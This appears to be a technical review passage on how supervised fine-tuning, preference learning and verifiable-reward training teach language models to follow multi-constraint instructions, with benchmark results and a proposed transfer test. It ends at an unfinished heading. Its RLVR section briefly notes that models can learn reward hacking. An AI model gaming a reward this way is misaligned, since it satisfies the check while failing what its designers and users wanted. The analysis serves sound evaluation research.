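# Limits of supervised fine-tuning and preference learning for teaching language models to follow instructions with many constraints

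## How language models are trained and tested on instructions with many constraints

Many instructions to large language models name a task and then add requirements for the answer, such as a length, a layout, certain words or a tone. Developers further train models to meet these requirements using example answers, comparisons between answers and, more recently, the results of automatic checks. Researchers disagree about how well this training generalizes to requirements absent from the training data, and about how much it weakens a model's other abilities.

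Suppose a user needs text for a travel leaflet and writes: "Describe Lisbon. Use at most three sentences and no commas. Use the word 'river' at least twice, keep a warm tone and end with the exact phrase 'Plan your visit today.'" A model might answer: "Lisbon welcomes you with steep lanes, bright tiles and the smell of grilled sardines. Stroll down to the river at dusk and let the river breeze walk you home. Plan your visit today." The answer has three sentences, uses "river" twice, has a warm tone and ends with the required phrase, but the comma after "lanes" breaks the rule against commas. Most readers would overlook the comma, but the answer would be useless as input to software that splits text at every comma.

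The task is to describe Lisbon. Each of the five other requirements is a constraint, meaning a single requirement on the answer that the instruction states in addition to the task. A constraint can conflict with the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur more than once. A model can hardly obey that constraint and still write a usable recipe. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as both satisfying the explicit constraints and doing the job the user asked for.

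Four of the Lisbon constraints are hard constraints, which a short program can check by counting sentences or searching for a comma. The warm tone is a soft constraint, which a person or another model has to judge. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that code was better at judging hard constraints and a language model was better at judging soft ones, though neither was close to reliable. Each judge compared two answers and picked the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, automatically generated code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and the language model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, the code was correct in 13.2% of cases and the model in 48.1%. Scores below 50% presumably reflect ties, in which a judge rated both answers alike.

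A constraint template is a constraint with blanks to fill, such as "use at most N sentences". Setting N to 3 gives the Lisbon constraint. A constraint is unseen if its template did not occur in training. For a model trained on "at most 3 sentences", "at most 20 sentences" counts as seen because it has the same template, even if the number 20 never came up in training.

### From continuing text to following instructions

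In pre-training, the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it does not dependably follow instructions, including constraints such as a three-sentence limit. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, uses the question "What is the capital of France?" as an example. A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a model with further training answers that it is Paris. Lambert also gave a base model from Meta's Llama 3.1 family the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and a remark about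 the calendar of 2009.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is further training of a model on prompts paired with example answers, which it learns to reproduce token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that OpenAI later used, slightly changed, for ChatGPT. Hired contractors wrote the answers to its roughly 13,000 SFT prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used some 939,000 prompts, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote many of the answers. Just under 30,000 of these examples target constraints. For these, GPT-4o received an invented persona and a sample constraint, wrote a new instruction in that persona's voice and then answered it. SFT uses off-policy data, meaning answers from a source other than the model in training,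 so the model makes no attempts of its own that could be judged.

**Preference learning** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** first uses these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. For this step, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank four to nine sampled answers to each. The main model then answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data.

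A reward model only roughly approximates the judgments of the people whose rankings it learned from, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Developers therefore penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. When the contractors evaluated finished models, they noted whether an answer satisfied the constraint in its instruction, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

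**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the main model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues took four answers from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer in the pair, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected answer. They also built almost 20,000 pairs specifically for constraints. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the relaxed prompt, which breaks the original constraint, became the rejected answer. Some of the other pairs are on-policy in the sense that they include an answer from the team's own SFT model, but all the pairs stay fixed while DPO runs.

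**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** samples answers as RLHF does, but scores them with automatic checks instead of a reward model. It needs prompts and, for each constraint template, a program that checks whether an answer complies, but nobody has to write or rank answers. Lambert and colleagues assembled about 15,000 prompts with constraints and gave each answer 10 points if it passed the check and none if it failed. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. Under such a scheme, the Lisbon answer with its comma scores lower than a comma-free version, even if the comma-free version is duller. However, a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what its designers wanted to measure.

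| Method | Data it needs | What judges the answers | Does the model train on its own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with finished answers | Nothing; each example counts as correct | No |
| RLHF | Ranked answers, then prompts alone | A reward model fitted to the rankings | Yes |
| DPO | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | People or another model, before training starts | Only where the pairs include its earlier answers |
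| RLVR | Prompts with a checking program | The program | Yes |

In practice, developers combine these methods. *Tülu 3* uses SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to Lambert, several laboratories in 2026 train separate specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one model. A finished model's score therefore seldom isolates the effect of one method, so comparisons between training stages are better evidence of a method's effect than comparisons between finished models.

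### How an answer gets its score

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the starting point for measuring how well models follow such instructions. The benchmark uses 25 templates for hard constraints, and each of the four hard constraints in the Lisbon example fits one of them. Its 541 prompts have one to three constraints each, while later benchmarks go as high as 80. The team made the prompts by adding randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks. Random choice produces contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to filter out illogical prompts. They also used it to rephrase the rest, and then edited the results by hand.

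Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as written, so it can fail an answer for a trivial reason. If the instruction requires a certain closing phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type prevent a match. For loose scoring, Zhou and colleagues therefore test eight versions of each answer, covering every combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is") and the last line (often a polite farewell). The constraint counts as met if any version passes. Loose scoring can wrongly pass an answer, for example when removing the first line brings it under a word limit that the full answer exceeds. It also tests each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of an answer even if no single version satisfies both.

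From these checks come two success rates. The per-constraint rate is the share of single constraints met, which the literature calls instruction-level accuracy. The all-constraints rate is the share of prompts on which every constraint is met, or prompt-level accuracy. Three invented prompts show how they differ:

| Task | Constraints | Met, strict | Met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the aim of chess | At most six sentences; no commas; "king" at least three times | 2 of 3 ("king" occurs twice) | 2 of 3 |
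| Invite a friend to dinner | At least 50 words; end with "See you on Friday." | 1 of 2 (the phrase is in bold) | 2 of 2 |
| Suggest a pet for a small flat | Lowercase letters only | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Under strict scoring, the model meets four of the six constraints, a per-constraint rate of 67%, but it meets every constraint only for the pet prompt, so the all-constraints rate is 33%. Loose scoring raises the per-constraint rate to 83% and the all-constraints rate to 67%. The all-constraints rate is harsher, but it is usually the one that matters to a user, who would count the Lisbon text as a failure because of its one comma, even though it met its other constraints.

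The gap between the measures is large enough to mislead readers. When IFEval was introduced, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring, and met 85.4% of individual constraints under loose scoring. When Peng and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model, its four scores ranged from 79.7% to 87.5%. Crab-7B-DPO, a smaller model built specifically to follow constraints, met every constraint in 47.3% of prompts under strict scoring and 57.1% under loose scoring. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still gives strict and loose results for both whole prompts and individual constraints.

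These rates are all based on one answer per prompt. To measure what a model could do with more attempts, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Peng and colleagues found that two SFT-trained models scored over 20% higher on IFEval with 64 attempts than with one, which suggests that the models could already produce many of the right answers, but not reliably.

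None of the IFEval checks test whether an answer does the task correctly. An explanation of chess that gets the aim of the game wrong earns full marks if it uses the word "king" the required number of times and contains no commas. Goldstein and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, and a more serious one when developers reuse the checks as training rewards. The evaluation in *Jais 2* partly addresses it by giving zero to any answer that is incoherent, badly repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever constraints it meets, but a fluent answer that misses the point would still pass if it met them.

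### The claim and its rival explanations

Under IFEval's loose scoring, the share of prompts for which the 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model met every constraint rose from 72.8% after SFT to 81.1% after DPO and 82.4% after RLVR. But Lambert and colleagues had written their SFT constraint data around the same 25 constraint types that IFEval tests. Without that data and the persona-based examples for mathematics and code, the score after SFT was 53.6%. These figures alone do not show whether the model learned to follow constraints in general or only those 25 types.

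Pyatkin and colleagues argue for the second reading, that the usual training methods fit a model to the constraints in its training data and generalise poorly to new ones. This is the first part of the claim under examination. The finished *Tülu 3* model scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on 58 constraints from outside it. The new constraints are also harder, so the drop overstates the failure to generalise by some unknown amount.

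A model that can satisfy constraints one at a time may fail when several apply together. Ouyang and colleagues reported this problem when these training methods were new. Their model followed explicit constraints more often than its predecessor, GPT-3, but its performance dropped when an instruction contained several of them, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

The last part is damage to other abilities. Further training can make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting, and the 2022 model got worse at reading comprehension and translation. When Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to train a model on constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Peng and colleagues saw no such general decline after similar training, so the damage is not inevitable.

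Those who accept some version of the claim explain it in different ways, and the explanations call for different remedies:

- **The imitation objective.** SFT rewards closeness to an example answer token by token, so the one comma that ruins an answer may weigh no more than a harmless change of wording.
- **The coarse preference signal.** A verdict that one whole answer is better than another does not tell the model which constraint made the difference.
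- **The training data.** The methods could teach the general skill, but the examples cover too few templates and too few combinations for a model to acquire it.
- **The model's existing ability.** Training after pre-training mostly makes a model do more reliably what it could already do now and then, so a constraint beyond the base model's reach stays there.

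## What adequate generalisation would require

To choose between these explanations, we need to know what a well-trained model should be able to do with instructions unlike those it trained on. No training set can include every constraint a user might write, and a new prompt can differ from the training prompts in several ways. A model may handle one kind of difference and fail at another. The examples below build on the Lisbon leaflet.

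| What is new | Training included | The test includes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | "Use at most 30 sentences" | "Use at most three sentences" |
| Template | Limits on words and sentences | "Mention at least four different people by name" |
| Category | Rules about length and keywords | "Copy the second sentence of my notes unchanged" |
| Number of constraints | One or two per prompt | All five Lisbon constraints |
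| Structure | Constraints that all apply together | "If the leaflet is for families, mention the trams; otherwise mention the bars" |
| Scope | "Use no commas" for the whole answer | "Use no commas in the section on food" |
| Setting | A single message | A ban on commas three messages back, or in a system prompt |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

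Changing only the number in a constraint can make a model fail, although this looks like the easiest kind of generalisation, since a model that can keep to 30 sentences ought to manage three. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit in steps of ten from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail many of them. They then built IFEval++, which turns each IFEval prompt into a set of ten similar prompts. Some have new wording, some a new value or task, and some an extra requirement that the scoring ignores. A model gets credit only if it passes all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only about 78% of the sets, a relative drop of 18.3%.

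Part of that fall is expected because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 does so more often, which means its failures cluster in particular sets and it is more consistent than the drop suggests. The score of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell by 61.8%.

Whether a constraint counts as a new template or a new category is a matter of judgement. For a model trained on IFEval's constraints, naming four people is a new template, but it is similar to repeating a keyword four times, which the model has been trained on. IFBench, the benchmark from Pyatkin and colleagues, includes a constraint less like anything in IFEval, which is to keep two statements for every question. Scores on "unseen" constraints therefore depend on how different the constraints chosen for the test are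 from the training data.

Structure has the best-developed definitions. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) distinguish constraints that apply together, tasks to complete in sequence, conditional branches, and nested combinations of these. One example asks the model to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it does not. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so even an excellent English description is wrong. A plain average over constraints would hide this, so their scoring accounts for which constraints depend on others. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly scores only the constraints on the branch that applies. Wen and colleagues also wrote variants of each conditional prompt so that the right branch came equally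 often in each position. Otherwise a model that tends to take the first branch might appear to understand the condition. In 600 real instructions from a chat service, they found that casual users mostly wrote simple combinations, while business and research users also wrote conditional and nested ones.

To generalise adequately, the model must also do the task about as well as the constraints allow and keep its other abilities. For example, "Lovely river. Warm river. Plan your visit today." meets all four hard constraints of the Lisbon prompt but would be useless as a leaflet.

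### What the existing tests cover

IFBench mainly tests new templates. Pyatkin and colleagues gathered some of its 58 templates from users, wrote the rest to cover core skills such as counting and copying, and kept only those that a short program can check. They added these constraints to 300 real, previously unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In one version of the test, the model sees a request and an answer, then must rewrite the answer to satisfy a constraint. IFBench has about five prompts per template, which is enough to estimate performance across templates fairly well but too few to estimate it reliably for any single template.

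*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers requirements that programs cannot check. Experts wrote each prompt and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for it, and a language model judges the answer against every criterion. GPT-5 met all criteria on 86.9% of single-message prompts, 73.9% of those with instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and 72.8% of those with system prompts. The difference in setting may not explain the whole gap, because the system-prompt conversations also have more criteria, about ten on average against seven for single messages. The benchmark includes only prompts on which a model had already failed, so these rates are probably lower than a user would see in everyday work. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark from November, also combines several turns with several constraints.

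*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) goes further in both the number of constraints and their structure. Its 75 public prompts come with 1,559 criteria, and the tasks resemble office work such as scheduling and business writing. Some constraints depend on others, some apply only under a condition, and some have to be inferred from the situation. The team also tested the judge. For each criterion, an expert graded an answer by hand and compared the verdict with the judge's. The expert then edited the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. This process exposed a problem with a criterion against alliteration in a poem, which had led the judge to object to the phrase "his heart".

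Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, reports that training a small model on a companion set to ComplexConstraints raised its AdvancedIF score. Surge AI also supplied the experts for AdvancedIF, so the gain is weaker evidence of transfer than it would be if unrelated teams had written the two tests.

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, varies how much of the text each constraint applies to. The model drafts a document, usually from an outline whose sections carry their own constraints. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the section on history must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. The scoring checks only that section for these features. Two of the ten task groups have no outline, and in those every constraint applies to the whole text.

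| | IFBench | AdvancedIF | ComplexConstraints | LIFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 | 1,645 | 75 | 784 |
| Constraints or criteria per prompt | 1–2 | 6–10 on average | 10–40 | Up to 80 |
| Structure | Together | Together, some conditional | Together, dependent, conditional | Together |
| Scope | Whole answer | Whole answer | Whole answer | Section or whole answer |
| Setting | One message, or a request to rewrite | One message, long conversation, system prompt | One message | One message |
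| Judge | Program | Language model | Language model | Both |
| Does the score cover content? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the four covers every kind of novelty. They also cannot show whether a model has kept unrelated abilities, which requires separate tests before and after training.

Strong models score close to the maximum on LIFT-Bench's section-level constraints, but no model scores above 0.85 on either group of whole-text tasks. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 on tasks with sections and 0.71 on tasks without them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, drops less, from 0.95 to 0.84. Scores are lower on the whole-text tasks even though those tasks have roughly a tenth as many constraints. One plausible reason is that a model can handle a section's rules while writing that section, but has to follow a whole-text rule throughout.

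However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of scope, because the tasks with and without outlines come from separate generation runs. Goldstein and colleagues warn that difficulty is not comparable between the two groups. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scores higher on whole texts (0.71 against 0.59), probably because the section-level tasks have too many constraints for it to follow. The judge's agreement with human graders was also imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

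### Where models stand

In July 2025, most leading models scored below 50% on IFBench, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built the benchmark, reported that by May 2026 xAI's Grok 4.20 had reached 82.9%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was among the strongest models overall. The top score had hardly changed by November 2026, when Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, with 83.3%.

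Models have more room to improve on the rubric tests. On ComplexConstraints, the best model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of prompts. With only 75 prompts, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the order of the top few models means little.

Larger differences are informative, and some contradict IFBench. A beta version of Grok 4.20 met every criterion on 16.9% of the ComplexConstraints prompts, compared with 33.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are two points apart on IFBench but scored 4.9% and 38.7% on ComplexConstraints. Differences in how long the models were set to reason may explain some of these gaps. Even so, a high score on one or two hard constraints is evidently a poor guide to how well a model handles twenty interlocking ones.

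Newer models have not closed the gap on every test. On LIFT-Bench's whole-text tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 0.66, slightly below its predecessor GPT-5.5. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf, which tests work with long professional documents, to its overall index. GDP.pdf also gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%. Much of the difficulty is in reading and reasoning, so the score is only indirect evidence of how well models follow constraints.

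### What a rising score shows

The rise in IFBench scores shows that current models can satisfy most of these constraints, so the low scores of 2025 did not reflect a permanent limit. It is much less clear whether the models have learned to handle *unfamiliar* constraints, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 test templates with their checking programs, and another 29 templates meant for training. Any developer can now use either set as a source of rewards. A model trained on the 58 would gain on IFBench for the same reason that *Tülu 3* gained on IFEval, and its score would no longer measure performance on new templates.

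*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a benchmark score can become inflated. In "benchmaxxing", a developer optimises for the benchmark without training on the test items, for instance by using similar synthetic examples. In "benchleaking", the test items themselves enter the training data. Leaks can leave direct evidence. When researchers gave the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a few solved examples and a question, it answered, then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test. It reproduced 96% of the coding test HumanEval this way, while a comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. The study covered 20 benchmarks, none of them for instruction following. Its method would be hard to apply to IFBench because a request with constraints has no single reference answer.

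Benchmaxxing leaves weaker evidence, mainly a drop in score when someone modifies the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 coding tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after such changes. But the modified tasks may simply be harder, and greater difficulty could also explain the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on three copies of six reasoning benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on them than one trained on clean data. The best IFBench scores are more than 30 points above those of most leading models in 2025, so leaked items would explain only part of the difference if they had a similar effect there. Practice on related templates could explain more of it, since even training that excluded the 58 test templates added 19 points to one small model's score. Such a gain is real learning, though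 it may extend only to constraints that closely resemble those used in training.

Differences between developers suggest that high IFBench scores come from deliberate training. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that scores cluster by model family and that the skill rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use. This would explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could trail on IFBench while matching its rivals elsewhere. The pattern does not show whether the leading developers trained on a broad range of constraints or on something very close to the test.

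### What would count as a pass

In the May article, Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its index as saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. That decision is reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a score of about 83% is good enough for users.

In practical use, whoever bears the consequences of a failure is best placed to set the required success rate. A travel agency that reads every leaflet before printing can accept one bad answer in ten, while a company whose software splits text at commas without human review may not accept one in a thousand. Both should state the requirement as an all-constraints rate, the share of prompts for which the model meets every constraint. A given rate is harder to reach as the number of constraints grows. If failures are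 independent, a model needs to meet each constraint 94.9% of the time to satisfy 90% of prompts with two constraints, and 99.4% of the time for prompts with 19, the median number of criteria in ComplexConstraints.

Disputes about training methods should instead be judged by how much of the benefit of training carries over to new prompts, which only a test that controls for difficulty can measure. A model that meets every constraint on 60% of prompts with familiar templates and on 60% of equally hard prompts with new ones has generalised its skill fully, even though few users would accept the failure rate. A model that scores 99% on familiar templates and 90% on new ones might be fit for use and still show a real failure to generalise.

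### A test that both sides could accept

A sceptic will suspect that any good result comes from constraints that were already in the training data. A defender of the usual methods will suspect that any bad result comes from harder constraints. The following protocol deals with both objections:

1. The developer fixes the training data and discloses every constraint template in it. From the same starting model, the developer then trains one copy on this data and a control copy on an equal amount of ordinary data without constraints.
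2. Only after the data are fixed do outside writers, half of them chosen by each side, compose at least 100 new templates. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends test sets of this kind because measurements taken during training cannot distinguish contamination from real progress. The writers keep the templates private until the test is over.
3. For each kind of novelty, the writers prepare one set of familiar prompts and one set that differs only in that respect. They select prompts so that the starting model does equally well on both sets, which removes the difference in difficulty at the outset.
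4. Each prompt appears in several wordings, and each model answers every version several times. The margin of error comes from variation between templates, because a thousand prompts from five templates are evidence about only five templates.
5. Both sides inspect a sample of passes and failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes automatic tests for code that were so specific that they could reject correct solutions, and a faulty constraint checker could do the same. For soft constraints, the writers repeat the flipping test that Mehta and colleagues used on their judge.
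6. Graders who do not know which model wrote an answer rate how well it does the underlying task. Both copies also take a fixed set of tests of other abilities, such as translation, mathematics and open-ended chat.

The main result is a transfer ratio for each kind of novelty. It divides the gain on new prompts by the gain on familiar ones, where a gain is the trained copy's all-constraints rate minus the control copy's:

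*transfer ratio = gain on new prompts ÷ gain on familiar prompts*

Suppose the control copy satisfies 40% of the prompts in each set, and the trained copy satisfies 85% of the familiar prompts and 67% of the new ones. The gains are 45 points on the familiar prompts and 27 on the new ones, so the ratio is 27/45, or 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the whole benefit carried over to the new prompts, and 0 means none of it did.

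The two sides would have to agree on thresholds before anyone sees a result. They might count a ratio of at least 0.8 as support for the defender, one of at most 0.4 as support for the sceptic, and anything in between as partial transfer. The thresholds need a gap between them because, with 100 templates, chance could move the ratio by 0.1 or 0.2. The two sides would also agree on the largest acceptable loss in task quality and in other abilities, and a model that exceeded it would fail whatever its ratio. Each kind of novelty needs a separate verdict because the sceptic could be right about conditional instructions, for example, and wrong about new values.

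Only someone with access to the training run can do this test, so it suits research on methods better than comparisons of commercial models. For finished models, the nearest substitute is fresh private prompts. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a benchmark of professional tasks, uses private tasks for its official leaderboard and publishes some of them about every six months. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% in September 2026, to make it harder for developers to game the results.

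## The view that imitating example answers is the limit

A low transfer ratio would show that training had failed to generalise, but not why. One possible explanation is that SFT trains the model only to reproduce example answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, imitation can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate, but not tasks where a person can only judge the result. The model copies an expert's steps without learning why they were good, so at best it becomes as good as the expert.

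### The SFT loss

SFT adjusts a model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, give the standard form, which amounts to this:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

- x is the prompt, including its constraints, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer.
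- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the example's next token, yₜ, after reading the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the example.
- log is the natural logarithm. The log of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign at the front turns it into a penalty. A token with a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61.
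- Σₜ adds up the penalties for all tokens in the answer, and E averages these sums over the training examples.

Suppose the example answer to the Lisbon prompt is "Lisbon has steep lanes and bright tiles. Stroll down to the river at dusk and let the river breeze walk you home. Plan your visit today." This answer meets all five constraints. The loss depends on the probability the model assigns to "Lisbon", then to "has" after "Lisbon", and so on to the end.

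Lambert explains that SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, but developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to predict answers rather than users' questions. The constraints therefore affect the loss only as text that comes before the answer, and no term measures whether the answer satisfies them.

### What the loss does not measure

One example answer stands in for every answer that would satisfy the prompt. A comparison with reinforcement learning makes this precise. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two methods side by side, and their updates to the parameters come down to the following:

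SFT: the average, over example answers y, of ∇ log πθ(y | x)

Reinforcement learning: the average, over the model's own answers y, of r(x, y) · ∇ log πθ(y | x)

Here ∇ log πθ(y | x) is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of answer y, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. *GFT* (2026) shows that the SFT update is a special case of the other update. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise, and dividing by the answer's probability compensates for how rarely a match occurs. A comma-free leaflet that differs from the example by one adjective therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as a leaflet full of commas. In practice, SFT also makes leaflets similar to the example more probable because they share most of its tokens, but these include versions with an added comma.

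The same problem appears at a single position. After "lanes", the example continues with "and". Two models might both give "and" a probability of 60%, but one gives the remaining 40% to "with", which is harmless, and the other gives it to a comma. The loss at this position is 0.51 for both, although the second model would break the ban on commas here 40% of the time. Training makes the comma less likely, but it would reduce the probability of "with" just as strongly.

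The loss also gives every token equal weight. If meeting a constraint depends on one token of a 100-token answer, that token accounts for 1% of the terms in the loss. For example, meeting a three-sentence limit can depend on whether the model stops after the third full stop.

However, 1% of the terms can account for much more than 1% of the loss. Improbable tokens have a higher loss and, as *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out, cause large updates. If the model gives 99 tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the decisive one a probability of 0.01, the decisive token accounts for 31% of the loss. But this weight depends only on the token's probability, so an unusual adjective with the same probability would get just as much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early work on RLHF, made the similar objection that training for likelihood does not distinguish important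 errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones.

Finally, SFT never corrects the model's own violations. During training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues list it among the intrinsic limitations of standard SFT. Suppose a model with a 50-word limit has used 45 words and is still on the second of three points. Good example answers rarely reach that position, so they offer little practice in avoiding or recovering from it.

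RLHF, by contrast, gives the model negative feedback on bad answers, but this may matter less than it seems. In experiments that Lambert summarises, reinforcement learning did better because it trained the model on its own answers, and explicitly making bad answers less likely made no discernible difference.

### Changing the rules after training

The best-known evidence against SFT comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, a first round of SFT. They then continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. The tasks were a card game and street navigation, not constrained writing. Still, the prompts stated the rules, and the rules changed between training and test, so the model had to follow an instruction that differed from the one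 it had practised.

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them.

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions past landmarks. It was trained on compass directions such as "north" and "southwest", then tested on relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images, one from black card suits to red ones and the other from New York streets to streets in cities around the world.

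SFT used expert answers. For reinforcement learning, a program scored the model's own attempts, awarding 5 points for a correct equation in the card game and deducting points for errors. The program also reported failed attempts to the model, which could then try again.

| Test | Measure | After first SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | Games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
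| Cards as images, new values | Games solved | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | Correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | Correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | Games solved | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | Routes completed | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In all six tests, more SFT lowered the score and reinforcement learning raised it. The clearest result came from the text version of navigation, where the model could already use relative directions on four steps out of five, and further SFT on compass directions almost eliminated that ability.

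Some of the other results are weaker. The last test had only 18 routes, and its percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 completed routes, so the model completed only one fewer route after SFT. In the card game with new values, the model still failed about 85% of the time even after reinforcement learning. In the image version with new directions, the model completed no more than 1% of routes in full after training with either method.

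SFT also did poorly on the image version of the card game even under the rule it was trained on, never getting much past 30% with any of the settings Chu and colleagues tried. They suspect that the model fitted the many tokens of reasoning in each answer and neglected the few decisive tokens that recorded which cards it saw. They did not test this hypothesis.

The other result is that reinforcement learning helped more when the model could correct itself. With the same amount of compute, the score on new card values rose by 0.48 points when the model had one attempt per game and by 5.99 points when it had ten. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from feedback on the model's own errors.

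Chu and colleagues also tried to rule out the training data as the cause. They repeated SFT on the card game with examples whose prompts contained earlier mistakes and the checker's messages about them. The model still did worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself was at fault. That conclusion goes too far, because these examples added variety in the mistakes but still counted all face cards as 10, which is the rule the test changed.

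Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first. Every run that skipped SFT failed because the base model's rambling answers could not be scored. But when the team started from a navigation model heavily over-trained with SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

### When a banned comma shortens the answer

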